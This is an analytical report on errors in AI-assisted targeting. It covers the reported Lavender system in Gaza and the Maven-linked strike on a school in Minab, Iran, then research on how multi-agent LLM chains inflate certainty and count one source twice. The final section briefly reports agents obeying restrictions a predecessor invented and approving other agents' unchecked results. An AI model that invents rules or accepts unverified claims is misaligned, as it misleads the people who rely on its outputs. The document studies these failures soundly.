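Small errors at each step add up. Suppose that 90% of the names are right, that the right man has the phone 90% of the time, and that he is still at home 90% of the time when the bomb lands. Only the first figure comes from the officers. If the errors are independent,

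0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

so 27 strikes in 100 would hit a house with no intended target in it. The real total could be lower if the same phone mix-ups cause both the first and the second kind of error.

### Deaths accepted in advance

Two of the officers said they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with each junior militant. B. said the limit rose and fell, and at one point was five. For some senior commanders, the military allowed more than 100. Officers said they used unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive ones, and that the unguided bombs brought down the whole house. They often had only a rough idea of who was inside, and B. said that in the first week they didn't really count the people there.

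The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Sarah Harrison, a former lawyer at the US Department of Defense, told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that a military can't set a number for a whole category of targets. If the system wrongly flags a civilian as a target, killing him brings no military advantage and adds another civilian death.

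Wrong flags would still explain only a small part of the civilian deaths. One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. A hundred strikes on such houses, ten of them aimed at wrongly flagged men, would kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. A perfect list would prevent those ten strikes, but the other 90 would still kill 900 civilians. On these figures, about nine tenths of the civilian deaths come from the decision to accept bystander deaths. Ben Daniel makes the related argument that more precise strikes can do more harm overall if they encourage an army to carry out many more.

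### The military's reply

The military's full answer appears in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of people cleared for attack. It said it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or to predict who is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians in each strike. It denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said that Hamas deliberately operates from homes, schools and hospitals. (The six officers partly agreed about Hamas.)

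The military's denial that it predicts who is a terrorist is hard to believe as it stands. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, introduced as "Col. Yoav", gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University, and Abraham obtained the footage and slides. The colonel described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that humans made the final decisions. The military had clearly built such a tool, but he was discussing an operation in 2021, so the denial may have meant that the military no longer used it, or used it only to help analysts. The NZ Herald also describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool with a percentage score.

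The claim about independent examination is harder to assess. The military cited its directives, but the Jacksonville Beach case shows that a written rule is weak evidence of what people did. Both sides could be describing the same events if the military counts the check for a male voice as an examination. Analysts may also have looked carefully at some targets and barely at others. For the Gospel, a related program that recommends buildings and other sites, the NZ Herald describes an analyst vetting each recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the target bank. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

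### Testimony since 2024

Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding fits what the officers said about phones, but it doesn't confirm the 20-second review.

The main new testimony is in the documentary *NAZA*, named after the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, which Abraham directed with Rachel Szor. Abraham and Szor (2026) explain in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. The film is not fully independent of the 2024 article, because Abraham worked on both. He had also already published some of the film's testimony in his articles, so the original six officers may be among the 24.

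Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. O'Donoghue (2026), in *The Real “NAZA”*, written for a group that campaigns against what it sees as anti-Israel bias in the media, alleges selective editing and unsupported claims. Zlochin's objection could hold against an officer who only listened to phone calls, since he might not know what a commander or lawyer checked afterwards. It is weaker against B., who described approvals he gave himself.

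The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, called the film an attack on the state and said the military would examine legal action against those involved. The military had not yet seen the film, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*. Threats like this give the witnesses a good reason to stay anonymous, but their anonymity prevents outsiders from learning what jobs they did.

### Records that would settle the dispute

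More interviews by the same journalist would help only a little. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military gives access to its systems. Fairly ordinary records would be enough to settle most of the questions.

| Question | Officers' account | Military's account | Useful record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
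| How closely did analysts look at each name? | About 20 seconds, to confirm the target was male | An independent examination | Logs of how long each file was open and what the analyst read |
| Could they stop a wrong flag? | Not if it was on a man | Yes, by verifying each target | The share of flagged men whom analysts rejected |
| Did the score decide who became a target? | Yes, with a threshold that moved | No, it was a database for analysts | Scores and thresholds by date, matched with strikes |
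| Who set the limit on civilian deaths? | The army, in advance for all junior targets | Commanders, strike by strike | Written authorisations and the estimate for each house |

The rejection rate would probably be the most revealing figure. If about 10% of the names were wrong and analysts could recognise most of the errors, they should have rejected several names in every hundred. If they rejected almost none after the blanket approval, the officers' account would be very hard to dispute. A high rate would support the military's account, provided analysts rejected names because of the evidence and not for other reasons, such as too many people being in the house to bomb it. The military could publish these totals without naming anyone.

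### Compared with human-only targeting

B. defended the software by saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is reasonable, because angry and grieving people make mistakes, and nothing in the testimony shows that analysts working alone would have been wrong less than 10% of the time. The older procedure can't serve as a baseline, because it covered a few dozen senior commanders, and the military knew far more about them.

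A fair comparison would give analysts and software the same residents, the same data and the same definition of a militant. Reviewers who didn't know which method had picked each name would then check a random sample from both lists against evidence neither method had used, such as membership records found later.

A fair comparison between the software and human analysts would have to include the number of errors as well as the rate. Suppose analysts working alone were wrong 20% of the time but could produce only 500 names. They would put 100 wrong people on the list, while software that was wrong 10% of the time would put 3,700 on a list of 37,000. The software would have half the error rate but endanger 37 times as many people by mistake. Many of the junior men Lavender marked would probably not have faced a strike without the software, because the military wouldn't have known who they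 were.

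## How an outdated label reached a strike list in Iran

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US cruise missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 100 children. The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military, and US target records still listed it as military. Somebody had entered that label years earlier, when it was probably correct. As far as outsiders know, no program had scored the school the way Lavender scored people in Gaza.

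The strike still resembles the arrests and raids described earlier. Bloomberg reported that an AI-assisted system called Maven recommended attacking the school on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If so, Maven wrongly flagged the school, though the software may have worked as its makers intended. Some people who received its recommendations also seem to have believed it would have caught the mistake.

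The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, so most of this account comes from unnamed officials. On 11 March, *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (The New York Times) reported the inquiry's preliminary findings, and *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026, Reuters) gave a similar account. Just Security, a law and policy site, later reported when the building had changed. Bloomberg and CNN supplied most of the rest between June and September.

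| When | What reportedly happened | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013–2016 | Part of the naval compound becomes a separate school | Just Security |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the change in a tool with no link to the target database | Bloomberg, late June 2026 |
| After 2019 | Further reviews leave the military label in place | Bloomberg, late June 2026 |
| Shortly before the war | Commanders bypass warnings that the intelligence is old | CNN, 7 July 2026 |
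| Shortly before the war | Maven includes the school among its recommended targets | Bloomberg, September 2026 |

Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 182. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157, including 123 children. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, reports at least 157 dead and 95 wounded, and says the missiles also hit a pharmacy next door. US senators wrote in a letter that at least 175 people died. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. In July a separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died. Because 168 appears both as a count of children and as a total, someone may have mistaken one for the other.

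### A label that was once correct

When the school separated from the base, a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Satellite images show blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The school also had a "years-long online presence", according to Just Security, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still passed the building to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, with a code marking it as military. Officers there reportedly used the DIA's data to produce coordinates without checking the data against current images.

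The main target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Some target data that American forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

Even a small rate of change adds up over that long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one military site in 1,000 turns civilian each year. After ten years without a check, the share of wrong labels is

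1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

A list of 1,000 targets drawn from a database that is 99% correct would include about ten civilian sites. If somebody had checked every entry within the past year, the list would include about one. Age alone isn't a reason to remove an entry, since a runway recorded in 1985 is probably still a runway.

Newer imagery might not have saved the school. The imagery behind the strike was seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder, which would date it to about 2019. The building already looked like a school by then. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) describes a 2018 satellite image that shows playground markings and a football pitch. (This source is a fiercely partisan newsletter, but here it is summarising Bloomberg.) So either nobody looked closely at the old imagery, or somebody who expected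 to see a naval base mistook the school for one.

### A correction in the wrong system

In 2019 one analyst noticed that the site seemed to have changed and recorded this using a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. The people who acted on the mistake didn't know that someone had caught it. The same thing happened at Kenwood High School, where police came even though staff had cancelled the gun alert.

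The Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg should count as one source for this part of the story. The Decoder credits it to the Los Angeles Times but adds that the DIA responded to questions from Bloomberg, so the Los Angeles Times probably reprinted Bloomberg's article.

Others reviewed the site several times in later years and did not change the label. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the military had kept "revalidating" the school as a target and asked what formal procedure analysts have for raising a concern (Kaine, 2026). Almost nothing about those reviews is public. If the reviewers only compared the entry with the record it came from, they would have approved it whether the building was a barracks or a school, so their approval was no evidence of what the building was. It may even have done harm, because an entry reviewed last year looks current even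 when its information is ten years old.

CNN reported on 7 July that senior officers had a later chance to catch the error. Three sources said the officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*. The targets went on the strike list anyway. Two of the sources said commanders listed them for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

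How damning it is that the warnings were ignored depends partly on what they said. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. If the system attached the same message to every old entry, commanders may have seen hundreds of warnings, none of which singled out a school. Even so, a warning that applies to most of a list is a good reason to recheck it.

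There was probably time to recheck the targets. At an hour each, 25 analysts could recheck 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week, and the government had spent weeks planning the attack, according to a letter that 25 senators signed on 13 July (U.S. Senate, 2026). An hour should be enough to notice a playground, but it may not be enough to work out what goes on inside a plain warehouse.

American targeting doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. One former senior intelligence official said that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it's still unclear whether anyone asked for vetting.

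### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began in the 2010s, using software to help analysts get through huge amounts of drone video. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over the work. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, is much broader. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it the Pentagon's flagship AI-enabled software platform. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir's claims about its growth would imply around 80,000 now.

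Maven combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data from more than 150 sources. Officers can plan a strike in one program by clicking and dragging, and the software can suggest targets, rank them and help match them with weapons and fuel. Work on target lists that took hours in earlier wars now takes minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. By early April they had hit more than 13,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

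Commanders still decide what to strike, and Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself. It also can't correct the military's official intelligence databases, so if the DIA lists a school as a naval facility, Maven receives the wrong label.

Many people first asked whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, had chosen the school. Defense One (2026) argues that this question misunderstands Claude's role as one component of Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Semafor, a news site, describes it as quickly scanning and summarising documents. There is no public evidence that Claude produced an incorrect recommendation or an incorrect summary, which would be different failures. Claude could also have repeated the mistake in the DIA's file on Minab by summarising the file accurately.

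### A check that some staff expected from the software

The most important finding about AI's role is that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Bloomberg reported this in its September investigation, citing people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary for the Ukrainian magazine Focus, and Erfan's newsletter both include the finding. EconoTimes describes it slightly differently, as too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.

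Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Even if both statements are true, the school was no safer, because Central Command's staff used the DIA's label in Palantir's system, which they thought would check it.

A program can combine 150 sources of data without comparing them. The staff's belief is still understandable, because a program that draws on so many sources sounds like it would also detect conflicts between them. Maven could display a DIA label next to a satellite picture of a playground, and it might not have flagged the contradiction unless somebody had set it up to look for one. An officer who sees no warning could conclude either that the software checked the target and found nothing wrong or that it never checked.

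In the invented list used earlier, 1% of targets are really civilian. If Maven had caught 90% of stale entries, an entry without a warning would have had about a 0.1% chance of being civilian. If it had caught none, the chance would still have been 1%. An officer who wrongly trusted the check would underestimate the risk tenfold, and might well spend his time on something else.

This finding is hard to reconcile with CNN's report. Bloomberg's sources described people who expected Maven to flag old data and got no flag, while CNN's sources described warnings that commanders saw and bypassed. The two groups of sources may have meant different systems, since CNN placed the warnings in "critical databases". Or the warnings may have reached senior officers but not the staff who prepared the list. If Maven did warn that the data was old, the software did part of what people hoped for, and overconfidence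 in it explains much less.

The finding also has limits, since the summaries refer only to "some" staff, who may never have opened the Minab file. People inside an inquiry may find it convenient to blame a contractor's product, just as the contractor has reason to deny fault. Still, the finding fits the research on complacency, in which busy people stop watching a system that seems to be working.

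### Human error, overreliance or speed

In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Semafor that humans, rather than AI, were to blame for the strike (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). They said the compound was probably a deliberate target, meaning one chosen in advance, from a list Central Command has built up over decades. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The sources also thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

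Later reports have supported much of this account. People created the label and failed to update it, and an analyst's correction got lost for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. But the article appeared on 18 March, before the inquiry reached Central Command and before anyone had reported the 2019 note or the bypassed warnings. Its sources mostly explained how targeting normally works. They said that reviewers would have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours and could have asked software to compare old and new images, but they didn't know whether anyone had. The argument that AI could have caught the error is reassuring only if someone had used it to check. The article therefore explains how the label went wrong better than it explains why the last checks failed.

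Bloomberg cites officials who listed overreliance on AI, old intelligence, old images and staff cuts among the causes. Erfan's headline, "Pentagon Blames AI", goes further than both his article, which describes three failures that compounded each other, and the Pentagon, which has published no findings.

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That doesn't conflict with Bloomberg's account, because Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. A human judge also signed the warrant for Robert Dillon, but knowing who approved an action does little to establish what information that person relied on.

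A third explanation is that the pace of the war left too little time for verification. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, argues that American forces are moving ever faster from data to an attack, while no rule obliges them to stop when an attack has badly harmed civilians. CNN's sources, who spoke of expediency, give this explanation some direct support. Albergotti also worries that reviewers may not keep up as AI compiles targets faster than ever.

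The label had been out of date for about a decade, so speed can't explain why it was wrong. Commanders chose to strike 1,000 targets in a day, and Maven made that practical. If preparing each target had still taken hours, the first day's list would probably have been shorter, and the weaker entries might have been left off. In Gaza, similarly, officers wanted more names than their strongest evidence could supply.

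The main disagreement is over what would have happened without Maven. The label had remained despite one correction and several human reviews, so an older, slower process could easily have led to a strike on the school too. But staff who spent hours on each target would have had more chances to look at a recent picture. The evidence is strongest for the human errors before the war, which the reports describe in some detail. The evidence for the decision to skip a recheck comes from three unnamed sources, and the claim that trust in Maven made a difference is plausible but has even less support.

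### The team that didn't look

A military programme launched in 2022 called for staff to map where civilians were before an attack and study the risks to them. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut staff working on civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team fell from ten to one, according to Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. Nobody on that team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

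This was probably the most valuable of the missing checks, because these specialists would be much less likely to make the same mistakes as a target analyst. A target analyst confirming an entry asks whether the building is still the naval facility on file, while someone mapping civilians asks who is in the area and would have no particular reason to start from the DIA's label.

The cuts seem to have mattered. At 15 minutes a target, looking for civilians at 1,000 sites takes 250 hours. Ten people could do that in 25 hours each, but one person would need more than six working weeks. Even a full team might not have seen the target list in time, or commanders might have ignored its advice, as they reportedly ignored the other warnings. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians over the previous year, though some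 of these officials may have been defending their own work.

The Pentagon's inspector general completed an evaluation of the 2022 plan in May 2026. It found that officials had effectively been shutting down parts of the plan, which may have broken federal law because Congress had required the programme (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Turse (2026) wrote in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the department had also scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. An assistant may help one overworked person read faster, but if it uses the same target records as everyone else, it will be a poor substitute for nine colleagues who might have checked other sources.

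### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target isn't civilian. An army therefore can't bomb a site just because its database lists it as military. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and the 25 senators invoked that duty in their letter.

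Feasible precautions are roughly those that are practically possible in the circumstances. A crew with two minutes to hit a moving missile launcher can take few. But when a school has stood in the same place for years, planners could have looked at a new image weeks earlier. Human Rights Watch concluded in *Iran* (2026), on 12 March, that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. It relied on press accounts of a preliminary inquiry, but later information has strengthened its case.

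An individual officer can reasonably trust the DIA, since nobody running a war can personally inspect 1,000 buildings. US courts make a similar allowance for police who act on a colleague's warrant. This is a weaker defense of the commanders here, because someone in the chain had to verify the targets, and commanders had reportedly received a message that they needed verifying again. Palantir could not take over that duty by selling them software.

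The same treaty says that, when in doubt, an army should presume a school is civilian. This rule would have saved the children in Minab only if somebody had doubted the label. The analyst in 2019 apparently did, but the people planning the strike never learned of her doubt and thought they were looking at a naval base.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school stood on an active Iranian cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). A working base next door could have been a lawful target, but the fence and separate entrances made it possible to treat the school differently from the base. Semafor's military experts said planners would have removed the building from the list if they had known it was a school.

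The UN mission found reasonable grounds to think that the United States had committed a war crime by directing an attack at a civilian building. That charge is normally harder to sustain if the attacker made an honest mistake about what the building was. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough, so it would matter to a prosecutor who saw the warnings and what was in them. An American court would consider similar questions under the Franks test for misleading affidavits.

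### An inquiry that nobody has published

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of a damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. President Trump had at first suggested that Iran was to blame.

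The third stage is a full review of the images and intelligence, usually by the DIA. As of early July, nobody had ordered it. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike, and one said the Pentagon was in "damage control". But a US official said an independent inquiry by a general from outside Central Command had taken the review's place. The DIA may also not have been the right body to examine an error in its own data.

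That inquiry sent its findings to Central Command in April. The official said it had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and needed more study. In May Cooper said the inquiry was nearly finished. Congress still hadn't seen the findings in July, when the senators asked for the full report within a week. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a public release date by the 26th, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections, as Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also recounts. As of 23 October the Pentagon had announced no date, and Trump had already said he didn't think "there can be a conclusive report".

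The secrecy caused practical as well as political problems. CNN's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with people involved in the strike, so only a handful of officers could read them. American forces were still bombing Iran, and a detailed account of how the database had failed could have helped commanders who were choosing new targets from it. The public doesn't know how many other entries were equally out of date.

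### What changed afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September. Palantir said a new function can "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". The software can now point out inconsistencies in that intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing old targets before a strike.

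Erfan treats the new function as close to an admission that Maven had a gap. It is some evidence of one, but companies often add safeguards after accidents that weren't their fault. The change does weaken one possible defence, that checking for stale data was too difficult, because engineers had a check working within about seven months.

Whether the function helps will depend on what it compares. If the software reads only the DIA's files, it may find no conflict even when all of them are wrong. That would have happened with Minab if the 2019 note was stored in another system. Checking the files against a recent satellite image or a business listing could reveal the error. Some targeting experts have suggested an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, with any mismatch sent to a person. That seems cheap and useful for schools and hospitals, but an armed force could also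 label its base as a clinic, so a mismatch should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal.

Staff who believed before the strike that Maven checked for old data now have more reason to believe it, and may check less carefully themselves. To judge how far to rely on the function, they would need to know how many stale entries it finds in tests where someone plants them, and no such figure is public.

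Maven still can't correct the official databases. If it detects a school, an analyst has to get the correction into the DIA's records some other way, or the next planner who uses the entry will get the old label.

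## When AI agents pass results to one another

An AI agent can rely on another agent's output without checking it, much as Central Command staff assumed that Maven was checking for old intelligence. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model (LLM), that can use tools such as a search engine or an email account and choose its own next step. In an agent chain, each agent works from what the previous one wrote, and a person may see only the final text.

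### One possible match and three agents

Suppose a shop's camera records a thief, and the police give the picture to three AI agents. The first runs a face search to find a name, the second summarises the case, and the third recommends what to do. The search returns 20 candidates. An innocent man named Cole ranks first, barely ahead of the rest.

| Step | Text it passes on | What the next reader doesn't learn |
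| --- | --- | --- |
| Search agent | "Possible match: Cole, first of 20, poor image." It also saves Cole's name in the case file as a suspect. | How close the other 19 scores were |
| Summarising agent | "Face recognition matched the thief to Cole. The case file also lists him as a suspect." | That the match was only possible, and that the file entry came from the same search |
| Recommending agent | "Cole has been identified by two sources. Request an arrest warrant." | What the two sources were |
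| Detective | Approval | |

The second agent drops the word "possible" and counts the first agent's note as separate evidence. The third agent then calls the match an identification. Each text is a fairly ordinary summary of the one before. The detective could open the search results, but he has little reason to when the recommendation mentions two sources.

### How "possible" becomes "identified"

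Language models tend to strengthen claims when they reword them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues had five models paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or rewrite them for newspaper readers and patients. Another model judged which version sounded more certain. Most of the five were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. One radiology report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

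Certainty is hard to measure, and the 129 people who compared some of the same texts agreed only weakly with each other. But the judging model was closer to their average answer than the typical person was, so its answers are probably a reasonable guide.

Repeated paraphrasing made medical text sound increasingly certain. One Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. Changing the instructions reduced the distortion but didn't remove it. People exaggerate too, and earlier research that Belem and colleagues cite suggests that about 30% of scientific findings are exaggerated in media coverage.

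Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested much longer chains. They passed a 195-word news article about library repairs through 100 steps of the same Gemini model, telling it each time to share the important parts with the next agent. On average, about nine of the article's 26 details survived. Names and places lasted best, while hedges, quotations and attributions mostly disappeared. In a case like Cole's, the name is therefore likely to be passed on after the reasons for doubt have been dropped. Readers found the relayed texts more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

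Most of the loss came in the first 20 of 100 steps, and asking the last agent to write for a human reader restored almost none of it. A police force is unlikely to use 100 agents in a row, and asking for "the important parts" invites cuts. The chains also moved texts towards moderate confidence, so they could tone down an overconfident report as well as strengthen a tentative one.

Uncertainty can also disappear without any rewording. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the next agent needs a definite input, such as a search query or a value in a form. A field labelled "suspect", for example, can hold Cole's name but probably not the 19 others.

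Software could look for this kind of change. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares two versions of a claim by checking whether each implies the other. "Cole is the thief" implies "Cole may be the thief", but not the reverse, so the stronger version counts as "expanded". The same framework measures how often each agent keeps the source and evidence it received. Each score covers only one step, so losses can add up even when every agent scores well. If three agents each preserve the source 90% of the time, and their failures are independent, only about 73% of claims (0.9³) reach the detective with the source attached.

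### One search counted as two sources

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) uses the term "false corroboration" for treating several summaries of one source as independent evidence. It proposes tracing every record back to its original sources. Two records count as independent only if each has at least one acceptable original source and they have none in common. Cole's match and his entry in the case file come from the same search, so under this rule they couldn't corroborate each other.

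The rule can be too strict, since two reports that share a minor source may still contain separate evidence. It can also be too lenient. A second camera's picture of the thief has a different origin, but the software could pick Cole again for the same reason.

An agent can also mislead itself when it summarizes its own work. When a long task fills an agent's working memory, many systems have it write a summary and continue from that, without most of the earlier history. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) recounts a case OpenAI reported from training, in which an agent obeyed restrictions its predecessor had invented. In a police case, a summary could wrongly state that someone had already checked an alibi, and the next agent would have no obvious reason to check it again.

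Researchers have seen agents rely on other agents' results without checking them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "filing on unchecked corroboration" as a failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a run in which later agents committed to a confident probability without verifying that earlier ones had found any real evidence, though one run can't show how common this is.

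### Whether errors grow along the chain

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents. It tested 260 combinations of models, arrangements and tasks, keeping the instructions, tools and computing budgets the same.

| Arrangement | How it works | Tasks completed | Error amplification in the working records |
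| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and their answers are joined without comparison | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Centralized | A coordinator assigns the work and checks the results | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Decentralized | Agents debate with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

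The 17.2 figure is easy to misread as 17 times as many wrong answers. It is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced while working, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. The independent agents failed 63% of their tasks and the single agent 53.4%, so they failed about 1.2 times as often. ("Independent" here means that the agents don't talk to each other. It doesn't mean that anyone checks their work.)

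The three arrangements in which agents check one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent but completed about the same share of tasks. Results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, where agents can investigate separate questions at the same time, a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each move depends on the last, every multi-agent arrangement did worse than a single agent. A police investigation involves both kinds of work. Agents could collect phone and payment records separately, but everything they collect about Cole depends on the search that produced his name.

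*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven popular systems and sorts their failures into 14 types. Verification problems made up 23.5% of failures, including missing or incomplete checks (8.2%) and checks that approved something wrong (9.1%). Poor system design and misunderstandings between agents were both more common. But when a chain of agents delivers a wrong answer, any check it had has also failed, whatever caused the original mistake.

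*Think Locally, Explain Globally*, a 2026 study of AI investigators, used the same categories and found incorrect checks in 66% of the failed runs of Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 14% of its successful ones. This doesn't prove that better checking would have made the failed runs succeed, because a wrong answer has to exist before an agent can approve it.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that chains correct errors. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.42 to 0.27. When they followed individual claims from one agent to the next, 54.6% of the changes corrected or weakened the claim, and only 7.3% made an error worse. However, factual accuracy fell from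 78.9% to 76.9%, partly because agents also deleted true statements or wrongly changed them.

The result is weaker evidence of correction than it looks, because the published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first and an older Llama model always went third. Llama may score lower on this measure in any position, and the study can't distinguish that from real correction. The topics also make correction easier, because every model's training data covers photosynthesis but not whether Cole was in the shop.

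The arrangement matters as well as the number of agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats a false claim like an infection passing among agents. Early on, the claim spreads if

β × ρ > δ

where β is how readily an agent picks up the claim from another, δ is how readily it drops it, and ρ measures how closely the agents are connected. If four agents all read each other's messages, ρ is 3, so the claim spreads even if they drop it twice as readily as they pick it up. In the experiments, errors quickly reached everyone when agents were densely connected or worked through a central hub. This seems to conflict with the finding that coordinators contain errors. But a coordinator that checks a claim can stop it for everyone, while one that accepts it passes it to everyone.

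### Why a second model may repeat the first one's mistake

A different model can check the first one's answer, but this works poorly if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In a set of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

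More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both missed. Using a checker from another company helps less than one might hope, because models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two to seven percentage points more often than models from different companies, other things being equal.

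A model is worse at catching another model's mistakes when the two tend to make the same ones. Suppose two models each get 10% of their questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. The second model approves the first's answer whenever it would have given the same one. If their errors are unrelated, it approves about 3% of the first model's wrong answers (10% × 33%). If it instead fails on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those failures, it approves 30% of the first model's wrong answers (50% × 60%).

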